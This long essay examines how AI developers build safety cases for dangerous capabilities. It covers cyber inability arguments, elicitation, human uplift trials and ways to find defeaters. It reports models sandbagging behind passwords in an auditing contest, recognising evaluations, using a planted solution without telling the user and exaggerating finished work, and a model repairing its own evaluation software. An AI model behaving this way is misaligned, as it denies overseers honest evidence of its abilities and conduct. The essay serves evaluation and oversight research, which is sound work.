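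Nobody can show that a list of attacks is complete, so Clymer and colleagues propose a more modest side-claim. They accept that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, will inevitably miss some attacks. The developer should instead argue that its red team is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers at finding them. To do that, the developer first has to identify who those attackers are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be.

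This version has the advantage that a developer could check it by hiring a second team, giving it the attacker's budget and several weeks, and seeing whether it finds an easier route than any on the list. If the second team finds one, the first team wasn't competitive enough. Finding none is some evidence for the side-claim, though two teams with similar training may overlook the same things.

### Turning the threat into exercises

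The step from claim 3 to claim 4 uses performance on two sets of tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, as a proxy for the ability to help with a real attack. The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark them by checking for the string, and testers can make them as easy or as hard as they like. The vulnerability-finding tasks range from locating a publicly known flaw, given a short description, to discovering complex flaws that existing tools miss.

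The template splits the side-claim for this substitution into one claim about the tasks and one about the pass marks, and assumes that nothing else about the proxy tasks matters. Evidence could come from experts or from experiments with people. Forecasters could also use the scores to predict how the model will do in untested conditions. If their predictions are accurate, the scores probably reflect a more general ability.

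Goemans and colleagues consider the tasks adequate if failing either set implies that the threat is of no concern. Failing one set would imply this if an attacker had to both find and exploit a vulnerability and could get neither skill elsewhere. But public databases describe thousands of known vulnerabilities, and some organisations are slow to repair them. An attacker who picks one from a database needs much less help finding vulnerabilities. Unless the developer can rule this out, it should require the model to fail both sets.

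Capture-the-flag exercises are also quite unlike real attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) points out that even the expert-level ones test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines. This would be a serious fault in a test meant to prove a model dangerous, but in an inability argument it mostly makes the test more cautious, because a model that can't manage the individual steps is unlikely to manage the whole chain.

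The dangerous mistake is to choose proxy tasks that are harder than the real tasks they stand in for, and a company that wants to release its model has a commercial reason to do so. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem in a checklist for developers. Its example is a team that notices its first proxy task was particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

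### Pass marks that depend on people

The pass mark in this branch is the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Ideally, testers recruit both apprentices and technical non-experts, give them the exercises with only internet search to help, and record their scores. A model that scores no higher than the apprentices supposedly can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level.

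Suppose non-experts solve 20% of the exercises, apprentices solve 45%, and the model alone solves 30%. The model is well under the pass mark. But if the non-experts can't solve any of the exercises the model solves, a non-expert working with the model could solve up to 50%, which is better than an apprentice. Separate scores for the person and the model can't rule this out, so evaluators have to test them together.

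Now suppose the pair solves 40%. The non-expert is still below the apprentice tier, so there is no uplift in the template's sense, even though the score has doubled. The same result could count as uplift under other definitions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose cyber threshold is "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. In that developer's uplift trials, a rise from 20% to 40% might well be material.

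The people in the experiment also affect the pass mark. If the testers recruit unusually talented apprentices, the mark will be too high and a dangerous model may pass. If the apprentices get bored and give up early, the mark will be too low and the developer may hold back a model it could have released. Boredom has the opposite effect in a trial where non-experts use the model, because it makes the model look less helpful than it would be to a determined criminal with several weeks to spare. Goemans and colleagues concede that experiments like these may not reproduce the motives and constraints of real attackers, and say that an inability case is less credible without reliable data on human uplift.

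Good human data is scarce even at a government institute. AISI tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured as the time each would take a human expert. As of May 2026, AISI had timed experts on just over a third of these tasks and estimated the rest, and it had only a few timings for the six longest. The same label can also have different definitions. An apprentice in the template has one to three years of experience, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes apprentice-level tasks as needing less than one year. If a safety case describes the model only as "below apprentice level", readers can't tell which standard applies.

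The template's final claim also doesn't quite match claim 3. Claim 3 is that the model can't bring a non-expert up to the apprentices' level, but the final claim is only that the model did not score higher than the apprentice baseline, so a model that exactly equals the apprentices would pass. A developer should set the threshold clearly below the apprentices' score, which would also leave room for measurement error.

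### From "cannot" to "did not"

Between claims 4 and 5, the developer splits the claim by type of test: the model attempts the exercises by itself, the model attempts them with a human stepping in, or human volunteers attempt them while chatting with the model. The side-claim is that the chosen tests cover the ways this attacker might use the model. Testing only volunteers who chat with the model isn't enough, because a data analyst might be able to build an agent (software in which the model works through a task using tools), and the agent might do better than the analyst would by asking the model for advice. The evidence is mostly expert opinion on what each type of test can show, preferably checked by someone outside the company.

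In the setup this branch follows, a computer marks the exercises while a human adds prompts, adjusts the agent's software or gives other guidance. By varying the amount of help, testers can find the least that the model needs to succeed. This is more informative than recording only that the model failed, because a model that needs one hint that any data analyst could supply is much closer to the threshold than one that fails even with an expert's help.

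Claim 6 is the first claim that a test record can establish directly. A second reviewer checks the results to rule out mistakes in running or reading the test. The step from what the model did on one occasion (claim 6) to what it can do (claim 5) is a substitution. Its side-claim is that the testers drew out the model's abilities as fully as this threat requires. Testers need to put in less effort when the threat is an attacker with $1,000 than when it is a nation state.

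To support that side-claim, the developer would keep a record of the prompts and tools it tried, have someone independent review that record, and show that further training on worked solutions didn't raise the score above the threshold. The template divides the ways this could go wrong into insufficient effort by the testers and sandbagging by the model, on the assumption that there are no others. So even the lowest part of the branch, which looks most like plain measurement, relies on an assumption of completeness, much like the one about the list of threats.

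### Attacks that nobody has thought of

The other half of the cyber risk decomposition is the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. No one can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on safeguards that operate after release. The developer provides evidence that it monitors both the use of its system and the wider world for new forms of attack, that it has a procedure for revising the safety case if it finds one, and that it has an emergency procedure for taking the system offline.

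Feakins and colleagues object that this branch goes straight from a claim to evidence, with no argument in between. They think this misses a core purpose of the notation, which is to explain why the evidence justifies the claim.

The notation does sometimes allow evidence to support a claim directly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) lists this step, "evidence incorporation", among the standard ones, alongside decomposition and substitution. But the step is only convincing when the evidence bears directly on the claim, as a test record does on the claim that a model solved 30% of the exercises. A procedure for switching a model off is not direct evidence of whether the model could invent a new kind of attack, so Feakins and colleagues are right about this branch.

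A developer can supply the missing argument. Barrett and colleagues rebuild this part of the template with invented figures. One claim in their version is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They decompose this into detecting the attack within a day, revising the safety case, and shutting the model down within a day of the safety claim becoming false. The side-claim is that the developer carries out these stages in sequence, with no delays between them. Another claim is that a novel attack using AI would not do more than $1 billion of harm in seven days. They reach this by substitution from history, since in their hypothetical example no novel attack has caused such a loss in the seven days after its detection. They don't consider the result a strong argument.

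This argument is not conclusive, but it is much easier to criticise than a list of three procedures. The historical losses come from attacks made without this kind of AI, which might have spread more slowly than attacks made with it. The two seven-day periods also start at different times. The developer's deadline includes the time it takes to detect the attack, while the historical losses count only damage after detection. The earlier damage could be most of the total, since attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time without being caught. Even if every step held, the argument would show only that the harm stays below $1 billion, which is far from showing that there is no risk.

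The rebuilt argument also shows that this branch is not an inability argument. Claim 2 holds even without safeguards, but the claim about novel attacks depends on the developer noticing an attack and withdrawing the model, which is a safeguard. A developer that wants to rely on withdrawal should provide the sort of evidence that a safeguards argument requires, including evidence that managers would switch off a profitable product. Goemans and colleagues list commercial pressure to keep the model available among the template's eight defeaters.

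Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the emergency procedure doesn't work for a model with downloadable weights. Even if the developer can switch a model off, the benefit may not last long. In 2026 AISI compared models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as the best models released four months before it. If a new kind of attack depends on abilities like these, withdrawing one company's model may only delay the attackers until they can download a similar one.

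Barrett and colleagues point out that if some doubt about the monitoring remains, the developer has to estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how much harm it would do, which it can't do convincingly for an attack that nobody can describe. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. That seems more promising than trying to perfect the monitoring. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better protected against many attacks, including some that nobody has invented yet. But the AI developer doesn't run the water company, so its safety case would have to depend partly on other people's precautions.

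### The scores since 2024

When Goemans and colleagues wrote the template, developers relied mostly on inability arguments, which was reasonable because models scored low. In late 2023, the best models succeeded at fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks in AISI's tests. By December 2025, AISI reported a figure of about 50% and the first successes on expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years of experience.

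The next jump was larger. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level capture-the-flag exercises 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. A month later, AISI had tested a newer version, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

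A developer can't truthfully make claim 6 about a model like this, because hardly anyone with three years of experience would solve most of a set of expert-level exercises. A 50% success rate on apprentice-level tasks alone might not have ruled out the claim, since the pass mark depends on how apprentices score.

The high score removes the support for claim 3 without proving it false. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A developer might try to use that uncertainty to save the inability argument by raising the pass mark and testing the model against stronger defences. The developer would then need exercises that the best models still fail. AISI has concluded that undefended test networks will soon be too easy to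 reveal differences between the strongest models, and it is building new ones with monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

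## Checking whether the measurement can bear the premise

The strongest models of 2026 solve most of the older hacking exercises, but many combinations of model and threat still produce low scores. A developer who relies on a low score has to show that it is low because the model lacks the capability and not because the test is faulty. The score is good evidence of inability only if a capable model would probably have passed.

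### What a failing score is worth

In a constructed example, a developer thinks before a test that its model is 70% likely to be incapable of some dangerous task. An incapable model would fail the test 95% of the time and pass by luck the other 5%. A capable model would fail 30% of the time, perhaps because the testers chose poor prompts. The model fails. Out of 1,000 such models, 665 of the 700 incapable ones would fail, as would 90 of the 300 capable ones. So 665 of the 755 failing models would be incapable, and the developer can raise its estimate from 70% to about 88%.

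The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of the result if the model is incapable divided by its probability if the model is capable, which here is 95% divided by 30%, or about 3.2. Multiplying the original odds of inability (7 to 3) by this ratio gives new odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%, as before.

Suppose a reviewer points out that the model may be sandbagging, and this possibility raises a capable model's chance of failing from 30% to 60%. Then 180 of the 300 capable models would fail, and the probability that a failing model is incapable would drop to 665 out of 845, or about 79%. The reviewer hasn't found any sign that the model is dangerous, but the test now raises the estimate by only 9 points instead of 18. An undercutting defeater like this one pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1. If the ratio reached 1, the test would provide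 no evidence and the developer's estimate would stay at 70%.

A rebutting defeater, such as a single success by another team, can push the estimate almost to zero. Proof that the model sandbagged would also count against inability, because a model can only hide an ability it has.

To raise the chance that a capable model would fail the test from 30% to 60%, the developer has to believe that such a model would fail deliberately about 43% of the time. Nobody can support a figure like that very well. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) covers AI systems that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It splits the risk into the chance that a system can scheme, the chance that it will if it can, and the chance that this leads to an unacceptable outcome. According to the paper, the science behind the second estimate is too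 undeveloped for a core safety argument. The calculation is still useful without precise inputs, because a reviewer can ask how much any suspected fault raises the chance that a capable model would fail.

### Too few attempts

In a second constructed example, testers let a model attempt one break-in exercise 60 times, and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be above zero. A model that succeeded in 4.9% of attempts would fail 60 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.951⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a model with a higher success rate would do so less often. Statisticians therefore call 4.9% the 95% upper bound on the success rate.

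Even a 4.9% success rate could be dangerous, because an attacker can try more than once. With 50 independent tries, the attacker would succeed at least once about 92% of the time (1 − 0.951⁵⁰). So the 60 failures can't rule out a model that would very likely work for an attacker who keeps trying. To bring that 92% down to 5%, the testers would need about 2,900 failures in a row.

These calculations also assume that the attempts are independent. If a misconfigured tool caused all the failures, 60 attempts are no more informative than one. And 60 attempts at one exercise reveal little about the model's chances on a different one.

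Testers can often learn more by recording how far the model gets in each attempt than by running thousands of attempts. A model that never completes the first of eight stages is a long way from success, but zero successes in 60 attempts is much less reassuring if the model reached the seventh stage in 20 of them.

Evaluators can also score the model by its best attempt, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would get. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the *System Card* (2026), the document of test results it published with the model. It ran each automated test of AI research ability 30 times and usually reported the highest score. It also tested several versions from different points in training and used the best score among them.

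### Weak elicitation

In one of those research tests, the model must make a piece of low-level code run faster. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190-fold. With an experimental scaffold, it was 427-fold. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of skilled human effort, and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. Changing the scaffold therefore raised the same model's result from the equivalent of just under a day's work to more than a week's.

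Other elicitation attempts achieve very little. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Anthropic added instructions telling the model to use its tools more and write its own tests first, and the score rose from 80.8% to 81.4%. A tester who had tried only changes like this might have concluded that the model could not do any better.

Refusals can also look like inability. Later versions of Opus 4.6 scored lower than earlier ones on three tests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons because they refused to answer. A "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic makes by removing the safety training, did not refuse and scored highly. An inability argument therefore needs results from a helpful-only version.

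A helpful-only version isn't always an exact substitute for the released model, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that an earlier helpful-only version sometimes refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks when experts tested it. Anthropic also suspects that this version's scientific weaknesses, which helped to justify a favourable conclusion, were somewhat worse than the finished model's. The company says this modestly reduces its confidence in the result.

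Outside testers without a helpful-only version of a model may not know which model they are measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from deeplearning.ai, describes this problem in tests of Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the safety system sent flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. The switch appeared in a separate log, not in the answer. Through the API, the same prompts produced refusals. An evaluator who counted those refusals as failures would have measured the filters as well as the model.

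The best remedy is to try several kinds of improvement and continue until the best score stops rising. Even then, a flat curve shows only that the known methods no longer raise the score. The September card still describes getting the most scientific help from a model as "a challenging and error-prone process", even for experienced researchers.

### When the model holds back

Sandbagging is harder to deal with, because the model may be working against the testers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran to find out whether testers could catch it. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause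 confusion. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models.

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from tossing a coin for each model.

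The blue team restored every sandbagging model's full performance by training it on a single correct answer to a question from the test. This training was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because it sometimes raised an honest model's score too. But a developer making an inability argument doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging. If the score stays below the pass mark after this training, sandbagging is a much weaker objection, and if it rises above the mark, the inability argument fails even if the model was honest.

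Taylor and colleagues warn that this remedy may work less well outside the contest. It may recover abilities more easily from a password-locked model than from one that hides them for its own reasons. All the sandbagging models also came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The training example has to come from the same kind of test as the sandbagged one, because training on tests where the model was not sandbagging did not remove the sandbagging on the others.

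Anthropic's published checks rely mostly on reading transcripts. For Opus 4.6, the company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each one for refusals, deliberate mistakes, unhelpfulness and signs that Opus 4.6 was considering any of these. A researcher then reviewed every transcript with a sandbagging score above zero or a general concern score of at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

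Finding zero cases in 1,000 transcripts gives an upper bound of about 0.3%, by the same arithmetic used for the break-in exercise. This bound covers only sandbagging that the grader could recognise. The grader has nothing to find when a model quietly gives a plausible wrong answer, which is how the sandbaggers in the contest imitated a weaker model. The clean sample is therefore fairly good evidence against open sandbagging but poor evidence against this kind.

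Anthropic tried to cover some of this gap by looking for scores that fell during training, since a model that learned to hide an ability might get worse at showing it. Eight of roughly 200 tests showed a clear drop, and refusals and other ordinary causes explained six of them. On the other two, both weapons-related, some later versions did worse for reasons Anthropic did not clearly understand, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never puts into words, but it thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes mentioning it.

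The September check was similar but slightly smaller. Anthropic examined 500 biology transcripts from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 and 300 cyber transcripts from Mythos 5.1 itself. The grader gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging.

Another approach, suggested by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, is to compare a model's dangerous skills with closely related harmless ones. If a model is excellent at designing harmless laboratory experiments but strangely poor at similar dangerous ones, someone should find out why. This check takes little effort and doesn't depend on the model revealing its intentions. The gap wouldn't prove sandbagging, because filtering dangerous material out of the training data should produce the same pattern.

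Developers also have to protect the test from the model. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to fix the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. The company doesn't think this caused a significant problem, but it admits a misaligned model could influence the system that measures it. Giving this work to a different model, with a person checking changes to the scoring code, would remove much of the risk.

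### Models that recognise a test

A model that holds back only during tests has to recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can do this by asking each one which of 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Each model's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored higher than that company's older ones.

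This measurement has its own elicitation problem, because using the same questions for every model understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. The results also depended on which model had produced the real-use records, because all the judges found conversations written by Claude models more lifelike than the rest. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects by choosing questions for each model and adjusting the scores.

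A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. Anthropic used a tool to translate Mythos 5.1's internal activity into sentences. In one simulated conversation, a user came to depend on the model for emotional support over many months. The translations described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

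If a model recognises that it is being tested, this is a problem for a safety case only if it changes the result, and so far the effect on behaviour looks small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour.

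Those findings mostly concern what a model tends to do, whereas an inability argument depends on what it can do. Anthropic tested both in Opus 4.6 by suppressing internal patterns associated with being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but its scores on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly. The scores should have changed if the model had been underperforming because it recognised the test.

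This is some of the best evidence available on the point, but it has two weaknesses. The biology questions were not among the dangerous-capability tests Anthropic based its decision on. Also, when the company checked the suppression method in another scenario, the model almost stopped mentioning the test but still often showed internal signs of recognising it. The unchanged biology scores could therefore have come from a model that still recognised it was being tested.

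Developers can repeat the experiment on the tests that matter most. They can also use EvalDetectBench to find out which of their tests are easiest to recognize as tests, then rebuild those from records of real work.

### Tests that no longer discriminate

Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests from harder "rule-in" tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test probably lacks the dangerous ability, while passing a rule-in test is evidence that the model has it. A high score on a rule-out test, like those Mythos Preview got for hacking, removes support for the safety claim without refuting it.

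If nearly every new model passes a test, dangerous or not, the score can't help a developer tell whether its model is dangerous. This happened with much of the evidence for Opus 4.6. The model solved nearly all the problems in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, given 30 tries at each. It passed the rule-out threshold on all six tasks in a computational biology set, which no earlier Claude model had done, and it passed the thresholds on most of the automated AI research tests.

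Contamination, where test questions or answers have leaked into the training data, usually makes a model look more capable than it is, because it has memorised the answers. This makes an inability argument harder to make than it should be. However, a developer might also blame contamination for a high score that reflects real capability. Testing the model on new questions of the same difficulty would show whether the score is real. A developer should also check whether the answers are available during the test. In coding tasks where Anthropic had deliberately left a solution among the files, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

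Anthropic's automated biology tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on trials with people and on expert judgement to decide that Opus 4.6 was below the next danger threshold.

### Trials with people

Trials with people can show whether high test scores translate into help with real work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest public trial of this kind. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. Their tasks used a stand-in virus to model the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety filters off.

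Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The trial therefore can't show that AI gave novices no help, because a trial of this size would miss a true doubling more often than not.

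The partial results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, 21 were reached by more of the AI group. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

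A developer that decided in advance how much help would be unacceptable could use a trial like this in a safety case. If its limit were a doubling of the success rate, this trial would not be enough, because the upper end of the range is above 2. If the limit were a tripling, the trial would support the claim for the models and novices tested.

Applying the result to a model released in late 2026 would be a mistake because the participants used older models. Many also had trouble getting accurate answers from them, especially about molecular cloning, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A more skilled user might have got much more from the same models.

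In a later exercise with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reduced this problem by pairing biologists with experts at using AI. Five teams, two of which included specialists in plant disease, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from teams with specialists, and a team without one scored highest for innovation. Five teams are too few to measure the effect, but the exercise suggests that tests of novices working alone may be a poor guide to what a well-organised group could do.

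Anthropic also ran two trials with experts for Opus 4.6. In the first, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology worked on new biological methods for up to 20 hours. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without it. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat the result as a warning only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The second condition was not met because the graders did not broadly judge any plan likely to succeed. The result therefore fell short of the threshold despite the roughly doubled score, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the conditions chosen.

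In the second trial, experts wrote instructions for making a virus that is difficult to reconstruct, and graders counted critical mistakes out of a possible 18. Anthropic had earlier treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning, but lowered that threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the change did not affect this decision. It could affect a later one, because a model whose users averaged 3 mistakes would trigger the old warning but not the new one. There may be good scientific reasons for the lower threshold, but a developer should make such a change before it sees the new results and explain it in the safety case.

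The second trial is also a poor way to compare models. People using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical mistakes, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, but they had four days for the task instead of three.

### Falling back on staff judgement

Anthropic had no similar trial to use when its AI research tests became too easy. In February 2026, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

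At first, 11 said that the model probably couldn't replace such a researcher, even with three months of improvements to its tools. Three thought it probably could with those improvements, and two thought it already could. Anthropic then contacted these last five, some of whom had said other things that seemed inconsistent with their answers. All five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about what the model could do when they thought again. The company reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

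Anthropic describes following up only with the people who had said yes. Asking people to clarify inconsistent answers is reasonable, but some of the 11 who said no might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds. Because this kind of follow-up can only lower the number of worrying answers, zero is a likely result even if the model is close to the threshold. Anthropic should have asked everyone again, or at least a random sample from both groups. thezvi agreed with releasing the model with its existing level of protection, but wrote that the process behind the decision was "breaking down".

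By September, Anthropic had stopped running those automated tests on its newest model. The threshold had also changed. To meet it, a model would have to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress. The most important evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not replace them was that staff had used it extensively in their daily work and did not think it was close to doing so. They reported that it stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much it had finished and ignored important instructions.

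Daily use avoids several of the problems with formal tests. The tasks are real, the answers can't have leaked in advance, and the staff want the model to do well, so they have a strong reason to elicit its best work. But an outsider can't repeat the experience or calculate a margin of error, and the staff are judging their own employer's model. The public version of Anthropic's risk report also omits many of the company's measurements of how fast its research is speeding up.

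Some outside evidence supported the same conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and studied Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. The model did especially well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but performed below expert level on the two tasks that required the most judgement. METR tentatively concluded that the model's abilities were not enough to fully automate AI research or drastically speed it up.

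Anthropic is also trying to test models on its daily work. In CoBench, a model gets a copy of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Setting an expected score in advance is better than asking for impressions because reviewers can challenge the figure.

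However, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on the new test, CoBench, even though the impression of Anthropic's staff was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One possible explanation is that Mythos 5.1 tended to carry out shorter investigations during the test, which would make the lower score partly a failure of elicitation.

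## Finding defeaters and keeping them in the record

A developer that follows up only the staff who gave worrying answers usually isn't trying to cheat. The people who write a safety case have often worked on the system for months, and their colleagues are waiting to launch it. Barrett and colleagues describe this as motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards a conclusion they already want. They would give other people the job of attacking the case, much as a court sets a prosecutor against a defence lawyer, because they don't expect its writers to become neutral by trying harder.

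Their procedure starts with a mixed team, which for a cyber case should include at least security experts, safety engineers and specialists in frontier AI. The team meets regularly to attack its own argument and logs each weakness as a defeater. Internal challengers, experts from elsewhere in the company who had no part in writing the case, then look for more. Finally, outsiders such as evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers do the same. The developer revises the case after each round, so the outsiders don't waste time on mistakes the team could have caught.

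The evidence that this works comes mainly from practitioners. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved partly credited the reviewers' mindset, because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Barrett and colleagues expect the two sides' biases to cancel out or at least correct each other. That is optimistic if one side has all the company's data and the other has only a document and two weeks to review it. Unlike a prosecutor, who can demand evidence, an internal challenger may have to ask a busy colleague for it.

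### Ways to search

In a pre-mortem, the team imagines that its safety case has failed and asks for the most likely reason. Suppose it is June 2027 and a data analyst has used the model to shut down a pumping station. One engineer suggests that the analyst bought a stolen password and so didn't need to find a software flaw. This is a defeater for the team's choice of exercises, which tested only finding and exploiting flaws. People who would hesitate to call a colleague's test weak may find it easier to explain an imagined failure.

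A checklist helps with mistakes that people make repeatedly. Barrett and colleagues' checklist covers fallacies, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive biases. One item is to check whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout, since "uplift", for example, might have a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than lower down. Another is to check for circularity, as when the designers of an evaluation assumed that AI systems lack the ability it was meant to test. Some items are too easy to tick; any developer can say that it has "acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable". The more useful items require work, such as adding a threat that nobody in the literature is discussing.

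A counter-case is a structured argument that the top claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest having a separate team build it. Their paper, *Assurance 2.0*, presents a method for building safety cases that puts unusual weight on recording doubts. The counter-case team has the easier task, because one strong defeater is enough. But a team that starts from nothing may raise objections that have little to do with the original argument, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest turning the original claims into possible defeaters. This keeps the objections relevant, but the counter-case may then inherit the original's omissions. For example, a team that works through the developer's list of threats could challenge every item and still miss a threat the developer left out.

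Even without a full counter-case, analysts can usefully ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an analyst offers "passed N tests" as evidence that a system is reliable. But almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures are ignored, so the analyst restates the evidence as N successive passes with no other failures.

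Language models can speed up the search for defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) examined how well they identify defeaters in two case studies, and Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, describes practical experience with a similar approach. Barrett and colleagues place these searches in the team's internal sessions, which seems right because a model can produce many doubts quickly, but someone still has to decide which ones matter. The developer should avoid relying on the model under assessment to find the flaws in its own safety case.

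Other software uses formal logic to look for gaps. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) label each statement in a case with the object it describes, the property it asserts and the environment in which it holds. A program translates the labels into logical rules and checks whether the statements fit together. Their example is a case that a student called Tim is a safe enough driver to take a teenager to a football game. Tim's licence comes from a different state, a testimonial mentions an accident missing from his official record, and the case omits the condition of his car. In an AI safety case, such a program might flag a test of the API version that is used to support a claim about downloadable weights. It couldn't tell whether a practice network resembles a real one unless someone had supplied that information.

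### Arguing by elimination

Some engineers make the main argument by listing the reasons why the system might be unsafe and trying to refute them all, instead of trying to confirm that it is safe. This method is called eliminative argumentation. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason to think it false.

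One example of eliminative argumentation is checking a newly installed electric light. To show that the light works, an electrician starts with the claim that it is faulty, then rules out problems with the bulb, switch and wiring. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could be wrong. Checking the same three parts today could also miss a bulb that will burn out next week. Eliminative argumentation therefore doesn't solve the problem of incomplete lists. Its main advantage is psychological, because someone who writes down ten reasons why a system might be dangerous will probably take some of them seriously.

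Assurance 2.0 favors a positive argument with defeaters attached to it. A defeater can point to any node, whether a claim, a piece of evidence, a step in the argument or another defeater. It can begin as a vague doubt, such as "I think there's something missing here". Until somebody resolves it, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as "unsupported".

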